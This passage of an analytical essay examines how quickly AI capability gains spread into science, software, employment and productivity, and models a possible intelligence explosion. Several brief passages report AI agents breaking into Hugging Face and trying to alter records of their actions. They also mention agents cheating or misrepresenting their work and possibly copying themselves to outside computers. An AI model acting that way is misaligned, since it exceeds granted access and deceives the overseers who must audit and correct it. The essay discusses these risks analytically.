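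Chatbot adoption is weaker evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's argument than it appears, because people can open an account in a minute without changing how their firm works, much as factories replaced the steam engine but kept the shafts. Their argument is more vulnerable where someone can use AI without anyone else's cooperation. Security researchers could find more software flaws without reorganising an industry, and monthly disclosures reached four times the previous year's level within seven months of Mythos's announcement. The attack on Hugging Face also complicates the distinction between capability and power, because the agents used their capability to gain access that nobody had given them.

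### AlphaFold and the wait for medicines

In biology, AI has removed one slow step from a long process. Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and finding a single shape by experiment could take months or years. In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in CASP, a contest to predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Scientists considered a score of about 90 comparable to experimental results. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for over 200 million proteins.

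Medicines have taken much longer. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind founded in 2021 to design drugs with such systems, had none in human trials at the start of 2026. In January 2025, its head, Demis Hassabis, hoped to start trials by the end of that year. A year later he expected them by the end of 2026, six years after AlphaFold's result. By 2025, Insilico Medicine had reported results from a 71-patient trial of an AI-designed lung drug, but it had used different AI systems to design the drug.

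The steps Jones lists for developing a cancer drug help explain the wait. Researchers have to identify the mutation that drives the cancer, work out the protein's structure and function, and understand how later chemical changes affect its activity. They then have to find a compound that blocks the harmful process with few side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people. If a drug took twelve years to develop and working out the protein's structure took one of them, getting the structure instantly would speed up the whole process by only 9%.

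Better AI could still help without shortening any trials. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If AI chose candidates well enough to raise that to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many medicines. The physical steps would still delay the first of these medicines, but they wouldn't limit the eventual benefit to 9%. Human trials have not yet shown such an improvement from AlphaFold.

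### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. It assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models of the time or with the internet alone, on tasks resembling the main steps in producing a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% of people (about four of 77) completed the core steps, compared with 6.6% (about five of 76) in the internet-only group.

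Those numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval from about ten percentage points worse with AI to seven points better, so AI could have doubled the success rate or greatly reduced it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI, although chance could explain the gap. Finishing the core series required several successes in a row, so a moderate improvement on each task could easily go unnoticed in a count of four against five.

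The trial is good evidence that AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence about later models, which might be better at working out from a photograph why an experiment failed. But even a model that gave perfect advice couldn't make cells divide faster, and beginners would still need practice to carry out the advice.

### Which delays would shrink with better AI?

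Far more capable systems would remove some causes of delay and leave others almost untouched.

| Cause of delay | Effect of far more capable AI | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable results | Would weaken greatly | Proving reliability where a rare error is very costly |
| Checking | Would weaken where software can verify the result | Deciding whether the result is what people wanted |
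| Complementary investment | Would weaken in part, as AI could write software and redesign processes | Buildings, machinery and power supplies |
| Reorganisation of firms | Would weaken if AI coordinated well or new firms replaced old ones | Change in public bodies and firms with little competition |
| Liability and regulation | Would change little directly | Gathering evidence and changing laws |
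| Physical and biological steps | Would weaken only partly, through better planning and fewer failed attempts | Growing cells and following patients |
| Demand for human involvement | Would not weaken | Services that people want from other people |

The need for people to check AI work may last longer than test scores suggest. EconoTimes describes projects in which Ethan Mollick used Claude Fable 5.2 with AI critics and fact-checkers. The critics and fact-checkers found errors and proposed corrections, but none judged whether the work as a whole was too long, repetitive or dull, so Mollick had to.

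Customers' preference for human involvement also limits the spread of AI's effects. Imas told Patel, in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, that some goods and services are worth more because a person is involved. A machine that danced better than any ballerina would not necessarily replace ballerinas, because some of the audience pays to see a human dance.

Competition could overcome some of the organisational delays even if existing firms never learned to use AI well. A new firm has no old process to dismantle and can take customers from established firms. Hospitals, courts and schools rarely lose their users to new competitors. If AI became far more capable, software and other office work could therefore change much faster than they do now, while medicine and public services fell further behind.

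## What do adoption, output and employment figures show?

If checking and reorganisation hold AI back, its use should spread first, output should rise by less, and jobs should change last. American figures up to autumn 2026 mostly fit that order. The disputed exception is that employment of young workers has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, even though most firms report no effect on their workforce.

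### Two Census questions, two series

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The original question covered only AI used in "producing goods or services", and the share of firms answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025, the bureau broadened the question to cover use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could therefore have answered no in October and yes in December without changing how it used AI.

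On the survey's new question, about 18% of firms were using AI around the end of 2025, just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, and about 22% by July. If these figures are joined to those from the old question, AI use appears to almost double within weeks, but most of that rise comes from the change in wording.

Growth is comparable only within each series, and whether it appears to speed up or slow down depends on the unit. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that use grew by 68%, or about four percentage points, in the year to September 2025 on the old question. On the new question, use rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, which is about 35%, or six percentage points, a year. Growth therefore slowed in percentage terms but sped up in points, partly because the broader question starts from a higher level.

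The change of wording also weakens an argument that business use of AI had stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* drew on Census results published in November 2025, which were based on the old question. It reported an estimate that use, weighted by employment, had slipped by one percentage point to 11% and had fallen sharply at firms with over 250 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts the employment-weighted share at 32% on the new question. The old wording probably missed AI use in the legal, personnel and marketing departments of large firms.

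American firms have also become good at predicting how fast they will adopt AI. TechInformed describes a government working paper that compares what firms expected with what they reported six months later. In late 2023, firms expected their use of AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

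### Using AI and depending on it

Use is much higher in other surveys. One measures whether individuals use generative AI, which produces text or images, for their work. Another covered executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries (@IT, *AIで生産性は上がらない？*, 2026). Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had attended its training programme (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

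| Who uses AI in the United States | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Individuals, generative AI for work | November 2025 | about 41% |
| Firms in the executive survey, any AI technology | November 2025 to January 2026 | 78% |
| Small businesses in Goldman Sachs's programme | August 2026 | 86% |

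Most of these figures can be right at once. A firm with one user counts as much as one that has rebuilt its whole process, and a count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. The executive survey included older kinds of machine learning, and owners who sign up for a business course are probably more interested in new tools than most owners.

The higher adoption figures are a poor measure of how much work AI does. Executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% never used it. Only 18% of the small businesses that used AI had fully integrated it into their core operations. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies with over $1 billion in revenue that were scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly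 users, who could start using it without waiting for an employer to reorganise.

### More code, but few extra users

Software has the largest measured gains in output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a business-software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity in merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for approval. The average active developer had 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

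AI probably caused only part of that increase, and the size of its effect is uncertain, though the direction is fairly clear. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. To remove company-wide trends, they also tracked coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, give gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

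The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase may be due to chance. Firms that depend on old software may therefore gain much less.

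In the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, reviewing AI-written code became the bottleneck. The company that He and colleagues studied relieved it by automating much of the review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though design problems can take years to show up. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools and encouraged their use.

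Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the gains at stages of work closer to the customer, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the current year could have been using AI privately. The table combines the effects of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

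| Stage of production | Output as a multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

These multiples add up separate estimates, so the study did not observe a single group of developers whose commits rose by 180%. The estimate for autocomplete comes from people who adopted it in 2022. The decline from stage to stage is better supported, because it also appears within the first two generations of tools. Autocomplete alone raised lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%.

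Some of the decline is a measurement artefact, because AI writes wordier code, which inflates the line count. But wordiness can't explain why releases rose so much less than commits. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human work at each stage, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. At zero, neither could replace the other, and at any value below one, a shortage of human effort limits the gain from more AI. In Jones's weak-link formula with AI doing 80% of the tasks, an elasticity of 0.25 would cap the total gain at about 8.5 times, however good AI became. That cap is only a rough guide, because the elasticity comes from a highly simplified model fitted to the results for autocomplete.

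Customer demand is another bottleneck. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and the number of new Chrome browser extensions more than doubled from its 2023 level. But total use of each month's new apps, measured by ratings or downloads in their first three months, was flat or falling in the iPhone, Android and Chrome stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

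Demirer and colleagues conclude from this that the extra apps did not serve people's tastes better either. That conclusion is too strong for the iPhone. The share of apps with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but the number of such apps would still have grown if total releases rose by more than half, and by April 2026 total releases had at least doubled. A few more niche apps may therefore have found users, even though total use did not rise. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, so it can't show whether AI has made that software more useful.

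The two studies disagree about what makes the gains grow. At He's company, output rose with each developer's accumulated use of AI, but the researchers couldn't separate this from the release of better models. An invented release date appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Demirer and colleagues credit better models. Among early users of the coding agent Claude Code, the gain levelled off and then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The gain from autocomplete stayed flat during a period when its model did not change. But the early Claude Code users were also gaining experience, so the comparison doesn't establish which explanation is right. If experience matters most, output will keep rising for some time even without better models. A jump in capability could reach developers' output within weeks if the models matter most, though not necessarily their customers.

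### The gap among young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports the most closely watched employment figures. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The data follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could affect.

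They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). That gap was 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

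About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and people who change occupation count twice, so the gap does not mean that AI eliminated 19% of these jobs. Suppose each side starts with 100 young workers and five move from exposed to less exposed jobs. The gap is then almost 10%, although everyone is still employed. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at ADP's firms was only about 2% lower than in November 2022, and Wu's study of graduates found no spike in their unemployment. Some young people have probably moved to other work, possibly including jobs as home health aides, which have little exposure to AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026), updated in October, shows that employment of home health aides has grown most among the youngest workers.

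Several details suggest AI plays some part. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to support their own work. Most of the change comes from firms hiring fewer young people, as one would expect if AI took over simple tasks that firms used to give beginners. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks after adjusting for the education that occupations require, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore do not claim AI caused the gap.

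### Remote work as a rival explanation

Remote work may have reduced junior hiring before AI could. Beginners learn largely by watching and asking colleagues, which is harder from home, so firms with remote staff may prefer people who already know the job. *The broken ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) compared occupations by their exposure to remote work and to AI. When the paper analysed each separately, the results were similar. By 2025, the junior share of new hires had fallen by about five percentage points more in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. When it estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

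The timing also supports remote work as a cause. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the junior share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. The economist Joshua Mask found a similar result for pay (Temple University, 2026). New workers in occupations suited to remote work earn less than others, but he found no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

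Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap they measured persisted after they adjusted for remote work. The studies are hard to reconcile because one measures employment at a fixed set of firms and the other measures the junior share of new hires. AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home, so a small change in method can change which cause appears responsible. A decline that began before ChatGPT can't have come from it, but remote work alone doesn't obviously explain why the gap grew from 15% to 19% between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Both causes may contribute. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work turned routine office tasks into written, separable pieces, which would have made them easier to hand to AI.

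Employers report little change in staffing due to AI. In the four-country survey, over 90% of firms said AI had not affected their employment from 2023 to 2025. In Goldman Sachs's survey, 84% of the owners who used AI reported no effect on staff numbers, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added them. These surveys could miss a slow decline in entry-level hiring, since an owner who never advertises a junior post may not count it as a job lost to AI.

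### Productivity rose before most firms used AI

Output per hour worked in American business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates vary a lot, and output per hour rose 2.1% over the whole year. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

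The timing of the extra 0.7 points fits poorly with AI as the cause. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* gives revised official growth rates of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, so growth has slowed since 2024 while far more firms have started using AI. The faster average also covers three years before ChatGPT existed.

Executives attribute very little of the past growth to AI. In the four-country survey, 89% saw no effect on productivity from 2023 to 2025, and the average estimated effect on sales per employee was 0.29% over the three years. That is about 0.1 percentage points a year, a small part of the American acceleration even if US firms did somewhat better than average. These figures are based on executives' impressions, and they can't easily tell what sales would have been without AI.

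Workers' share of the value that businesses produce fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Replacing labour with AI would probably lower this share, but so would anything else that raised profit margins. The figure doesn't show which occupations or firms lost labour income, so on its own it is weak evidence about AI.

A transformation would also be hard to detect in national figures in its first years. If AI raised output by 30% in fields that make up 2% of the economy, national output would rise by 0.6%, or 0.2 percentage points a year over three years. Annual productivity growth changed by more than four times that yearly amount between 2024 and 2025. The J-curve could hide even more of the gain, because firms pay for reorganisation before they benefit from it. The figures are good evidence that AI had not transformed the American economy by autumn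 2026, but they can't show whether a transformation that has begun in a few occupations will spread to others.

American executives expect AI to raise productivity by 2.3% over 2026 to 2028, or almost 0.8 points a year. That would be about as large as the whole acceleration in productivity growth since 2019, so it should be easier to see than a smaller effect. Expectations vary widely, however, and 60% of firms across the four countries expect no effect.

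## When could one crossing bring sudden change in many fields?

If AI began to improve much faster, American executives' productivity forecasts would soon look far too low. Checking, reorganisation and physical work are most effective at keeping better test results from quickly changing society when AI advances in one field at a time, but progress in some fields produces progress in others. Better software helps almost every office a little, but AI research could have a much larger effect, because a system that outperformed the best AI researchers could help build systems that outperform experts in many other fields.

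The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper focuses on software because a laboratory can use a better model for research almost at once, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

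### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers. Software quality here means how much AI work a given computer can do, so doubling it doubles the AI research workforce. But new ideas also become harder to find. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. Each further doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and a workforce twice as large does that work:

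length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12.3 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 1.7 years |

At r = 1, the larger workforce exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Above 1, progress keeps speeding up without any extra people or chips, and below 1 it gradually slows down. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient, and a moderate difference in r determines whether they take less than two years or more than twelve.

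If r stayed at 1.2 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about four and a half years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that this is unrealistic because the formula treats improvement as continuous. Researchers, human or artificial, have to find a better method, build it into a model and put that model to work before they benefit from it. If each round takes some minimum time, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period. Progress can still be faster than exponential, which Ord considers the default outcome when AI's returns accelerate.

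A minimum time per round would also make progress less smooth. Training runs can now take three months or more. If every round took three months while the doubling time for software fell to one month, each new model would be eight times as efficient as the one before. Ord warns that larger steps between releases would give society less chance to learn from systems of intermediate power. But some rounds are much shorter, because developers can improve a model's harness or train an existing model further.

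The formula may understate what could happen because it includes only efficiency. Ord points out that AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that helped more.

### When people and computing power hold AI back

AI does not yet do all the research, and experiments need computing power as well as ideas. Suppose doubling software quality multiplies research effort by only 2^a, where a is between 0 and 1. The formula becomes:

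length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous doubling = 2^(1/r − a)

Progress now speeds up only if a × r is greater than 1. At r = 1.2, a must be above 0.83. If a were 0.7, each doubling would take about 10% longer than the last, even though progress would accelerate at the same r under full automation.

The value of a can rise as AI takes over more research tasks. It can also fall, because the tasks AI can't do become the bottleneck, as they do in other work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows how this could produce a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose two necessary parts of a training process each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the computing power that part needs to almost nothing, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other part.

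Computing power could be a tighter limit. By one estimate, 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone can't sustain an acceleration. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might help them do this better. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed.

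A related problem is that some new methods may help only on larger computers. One study found that algorithms improved the efficiency of pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, by 2.5 times a year at the scale of leading models but by only 1.5 times at small scale. If that pattern reflects how the methods work, a laboratory with a fixed stock of computers would eventually gain little from better algorithms. The pattern may instead have arisen because developers expected their computers to keep growing and looked for methods that work at large scale.

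### Estimates of r

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but they rest on weak data and on models that may be wrong. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck appeared, full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

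That timing depends heavily on the starting point. Under the simple formula above, a tenfold increase in pace takes 3.2 times as long as the first doubling if r is 1.9, and 8.2 times as long if r is 1.2. A tenfold increase in a year and a half would therefore require a first doubling in about five and a half months if r is 1.9, but in only about two months if r is 1.2.

Another way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that both have been tripling each year, which makes r equal to 1, the threshold. Other published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from 1.5 times, for pretraining small models, to ten times, for the whole development process. Those figures would put r between about 0.4 and 2.1.

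More historical data may not settle the question, because people did nearly all past research and the number of researchers grew alongside computing power. An experiment could separate the effects of labour and computing power by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each. That would be expensive, though *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that laboratories could run a cheaper version with AI workers.

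### The evidence so far

By September 2026, the feedback was probably too weak to sustain an acceleration, according to a rough calculation in the same paper. The calculation measures capability by ECI score, which rises by about 4.5 points when a model's software efficiency doubles. If r is 1, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double research effort to keep progress from slowing, or increase it by about 15% per point.

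The paper estimates the actual gain at about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since it launched its first coding agent in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high, particularly as a measure of research, which also depends on computing power.

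The conclusion is sensitive to the assumption that r is 1. In the notation above, a gain of 9% per point means that a is about 0.56. If r were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, a × r would be 1.07, and the acceleration would already be barely sustaining itself. But if the true productivity gain were twofold instead of fourfold, a would be only 0.28, and the feedback would be far too weak to sustain the acceleration even with r at 1.9. An average since February 2025 could also hide a recent increase, and the paper finds that the feedback has probably been strengthening.

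The other direct evidence comes almost entirely from AI companies' reports on themselves.

| Measure | Reported change | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of approved code at Anthropic | low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Research and development that AI did at Anthropic with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic |
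| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | about eight times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| How often AI made better research decisions than people | 50% for 2025 models, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| Share of research computing power that OpenAI used to run coding models | 100 times as large after six months | OpenAI |
| Productivity gain from AI among technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times in early 2026 | The workers, in a METR survey |

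These figures show AI doing much more of the work, but they don't establish that AI progress is speeding up. If AI did 26% of a laboratory's work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the laboratory would work only about 1.35 times as fast. The amount of code written is also a poor measure of research, as the small rise in software releases elsewhere showed.

The record score on the ECI, which provides an outside check, rose fairly evenly from September 2024 to June 2026, while AI went from writing very little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. GPT-6 Astra was roughly on trend in September. This is good evidence against a large acceleration in released models by then. AI may still have contributed, because progress might have slowed without its help. A laboratory could also have much better models that it has not released.

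AI still needs a lot of help with research. In October, OpenAI's agents, working alone, failed at most of its researchers' longer tasks. Chan and colleagues add that Astra fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, and that AI systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work. A researcher can't safely leave such a system alone for a month, even if it usually performs well.

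Forecasts vary partly because they concern different events. Chan and colleagues mention some tentative extrapolations in which AI completes research projects of several months by mid-2028. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark put a 60% chance on an AI that could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and skilled forecasters 8%, that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. A system could build its successor without tripling that growth rate, so Clark's forecast alone is not evidence for an explosion.

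### From AI research to other fields

Even a strong feedback loop in AI research might improve only some abilities. AI research happens mostly on computers, where agents can change a program, run it and measure the result. Much of mathematics and software development works the same way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the narrow abilities used in such work from the broader ones that most economic output requires, and the feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones.

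A shortage of data could prevent a sudden advance in AI research from bringing sudden change to every field. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can produce their own training material by attempting problems and learning from the attempts that succeed. In biology, they often need data from experiments that are slow, expensive and difficult to interpret. Such an advance could therefore bring jumps in mathematics, software and cyber security within months of one another, while drug development is still held up by laboratory experiments.

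An AI researcher might also find a way round this limit. If it discovered how to make models learn from very few examples, or keep learning while people use them, the discovery could remove a weakness shared by every field, including medicine, management and robotics. This is the main reason to treat AI research differently from other fields. A crossing in drug design, for example, would mostly produce better drugs.

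A slower feedback loop runs through the economy. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. This loop could sustain an acceleration even if software research alone could not. But it depends on customers paying for AI and companies building data centres, so the delays that slow diffusion would slow this loop too.

### Laboratories first or society first?

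If the software loop became self-sustaining, outsiders might see little of it at first. Forethought's essay *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), on the order in which AI's effects might arrive, describes three possible paths.

- **A silent intelligence explosion:** AI has modest effects until a breakthrough inside a laboratory quickly produces extremely capable systems.
- **A turbocharged economy:** AI takes on longer tasks across many industries, and society changes greatly before an intelligence explosion begins.
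- **Epistemics first:** AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, for better or worse, before highly capable independent agents arrive.

In the silent path, the crossing is abrupt but its effects are delayed. A laboratory could develop several generations of systems while its customers still used an old one. Employment and output would change little until the laboratory released the new systems or used them itself. The wider effects could then come very quickly, because the laboratory would be releasing several years of progress at once. Governments, firms and voters would still have much the same institutions as today when that happened.

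Forethought doubts that people should concentrate on this path. In 2025, AI systems already seemed close to being capable enough to drive important changes, large discontinuities in technology are rare, and people can adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough. Since the essay appeared, disclosures of software flaws have quadrupled without any known intelligence explosion, which supports its view that major effects can come before one. But most firms still report no effect on employment or productivity, so if a self-sustaining loop began soon, it could still begin in an economy much like today's.

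The order changes which preparations are useful. If AI transforms laboratories first, researchers need ways to automate safety work, and governments may need a plan for a coordinated slowdown. If AI transforms the economy first, governments will have more experience of AI agents, but they may also face mass unemployment and much greater concentrations of wealth. Forethought also argues that people can influence the order, for example by investing early in tools that help groups make good decisions.

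### Power and harm without wide adoption

A few people or organisations could change the world with AI that hardly anyone else uses. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in AI into a decisive advantage in cyber operations or military research, and that rivals who feared this might attack first. People with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade decision-makers. A government that automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

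If progress were faster, a lead of a few months would mean a larger gap in capability. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that openly available models were about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. At the ECI's recent pace, four months of progress is less than five points. If progress were ten times as fast, it would be about 47 points, more than the record has risen since June 2024. Laboratories or countries that are nearly level today could therefore be far apart soon after an acceleration began.

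In cyber security, defenders can use the same tools as attackers and distribute fixes electronically, so attack and defence could speed up together. Events in 2026 partly support this. Limits on access to Mythos gave defenders a head start, but fixes still lagged behind the discovery of flaws. An attacker with a much better system would need only one important unfixed flaw.

Attackers face more physical obstacles in biology, because they have to produce and handle a dangerous organism as well as design it. In the trial with novices, AI models from mid-2025 did not noticeably improve the chance of completing this kind of laboratory work. Physical limits also slow defenders, and affect them more than attackers once an outbreak begins. A virus copies itself and spreads from person to person, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to each recipient.

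A sudden shift in military power is more plausible through cyber operations than through new hardware. New weapons would usually take longer than new software, because even an AI far better than any engineer would need test results, specialised materials and factories. Chan and colleagues accept that these needs could prevent a rapid acceleration of technology. A state might avoid some of these delays by using AI to disable an opponent's computers instead of building better missiles.

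An AI system could also act without its owner's permission. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to alter the records of their actions. More capable agents might copy themselves to outside computers and keep running there. If AI did most of the research, a system with harmful aims could pass them on to its successors, and people who no longer understood the work might not notice. Isolating agents and limiting what they may do reduces these risks, but the July attack began with agents that were supposed to be isolated.

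### Disruption before the crossing

Society could also change abruptly before AI reaches any new threshold. Jedlička (2026) argues this in *Why do we need social singularity?*, against scenarios in which AI slowly erodes human control of the economy, culture and politics. In two such scenarios from 2025, by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, one kind of damage leads to another and people offer little effective resistance. Jedlička finds this implausible because disruptive technologies have often provoked organised opposition, as when English textile workers destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812.

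He uses "social singularity" for a sudden break caused by people's expectations about AI. A bank run is similar. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and make it fail, even if it was sound. People who expect AI to take their jobs or escape human control might strike, sabotage data centres or elect a government that bans certain systems. Such a reaction could prevent the development they expected.

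Reactions like these can be abrupt even when opinion changes gradually. Jedlička refers to the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on thresholds, which includes an example of 100 people deciding whether to riot. One person will riot alone, another will join after one person has started, another after two, and so on up to 99, so everyone ends up rioting. But if the person who needed one other rioter now needs two, only the first person riots. The two crowds have almost identical opinions, so it would be hard to tell from a survey which one was about to riot.

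Expectations are already both speeding up and slowing down AI's development. Chan and colleagues report that leading AI companies are spending more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo space programme combined, and much of that money is a bet on future systems. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

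Jedlička corrects a weakness in scenarios that treat society as passive, but he doesn't show that a social break is likely. He offers historical comparisons as illustrations and gives no probabilities or dates. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that failed uprisings can strengthen the existing order. He expects different outcomes in the United States, China and the European Union because their institutions differ, so opposition in one country might just move the research to another.

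How much a backlash could slow AI depends on what limits the research loop. If AI progress needs ever more computing power, local opposition to data centres could delay it considerably. If software improvements alone can keep progress accelerating, laboratories could continue with the computers they already have, and only restrictions on the research itself would stop them.

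## What evidence would separate a jump from the spread of its effects?

If AI's effects grow steadily for five years, AI may have improved steadily throughout, or it may have jumped at the start and then spread slowly. Figures for output or employment can't show which of these happened. To see why, suppose the effect in any year is the sum of all past gains in capability, each weighted by how far people have adopted it:

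effect in year t = sum, over all years s up to t, of (capability gained in year s × share of that gain in use t − s years later)

Mathematicians call this kind of weighted sum a convolution. The table compares a 100-unit jump that people adopt evenly over five years with a capability that grows by 20 units a year and that everyone adopts immediately.

| Year | Jump: capability × share in use | Effect | Steady growth: capability × share in use | Effect |
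|---|---|---|---|---|
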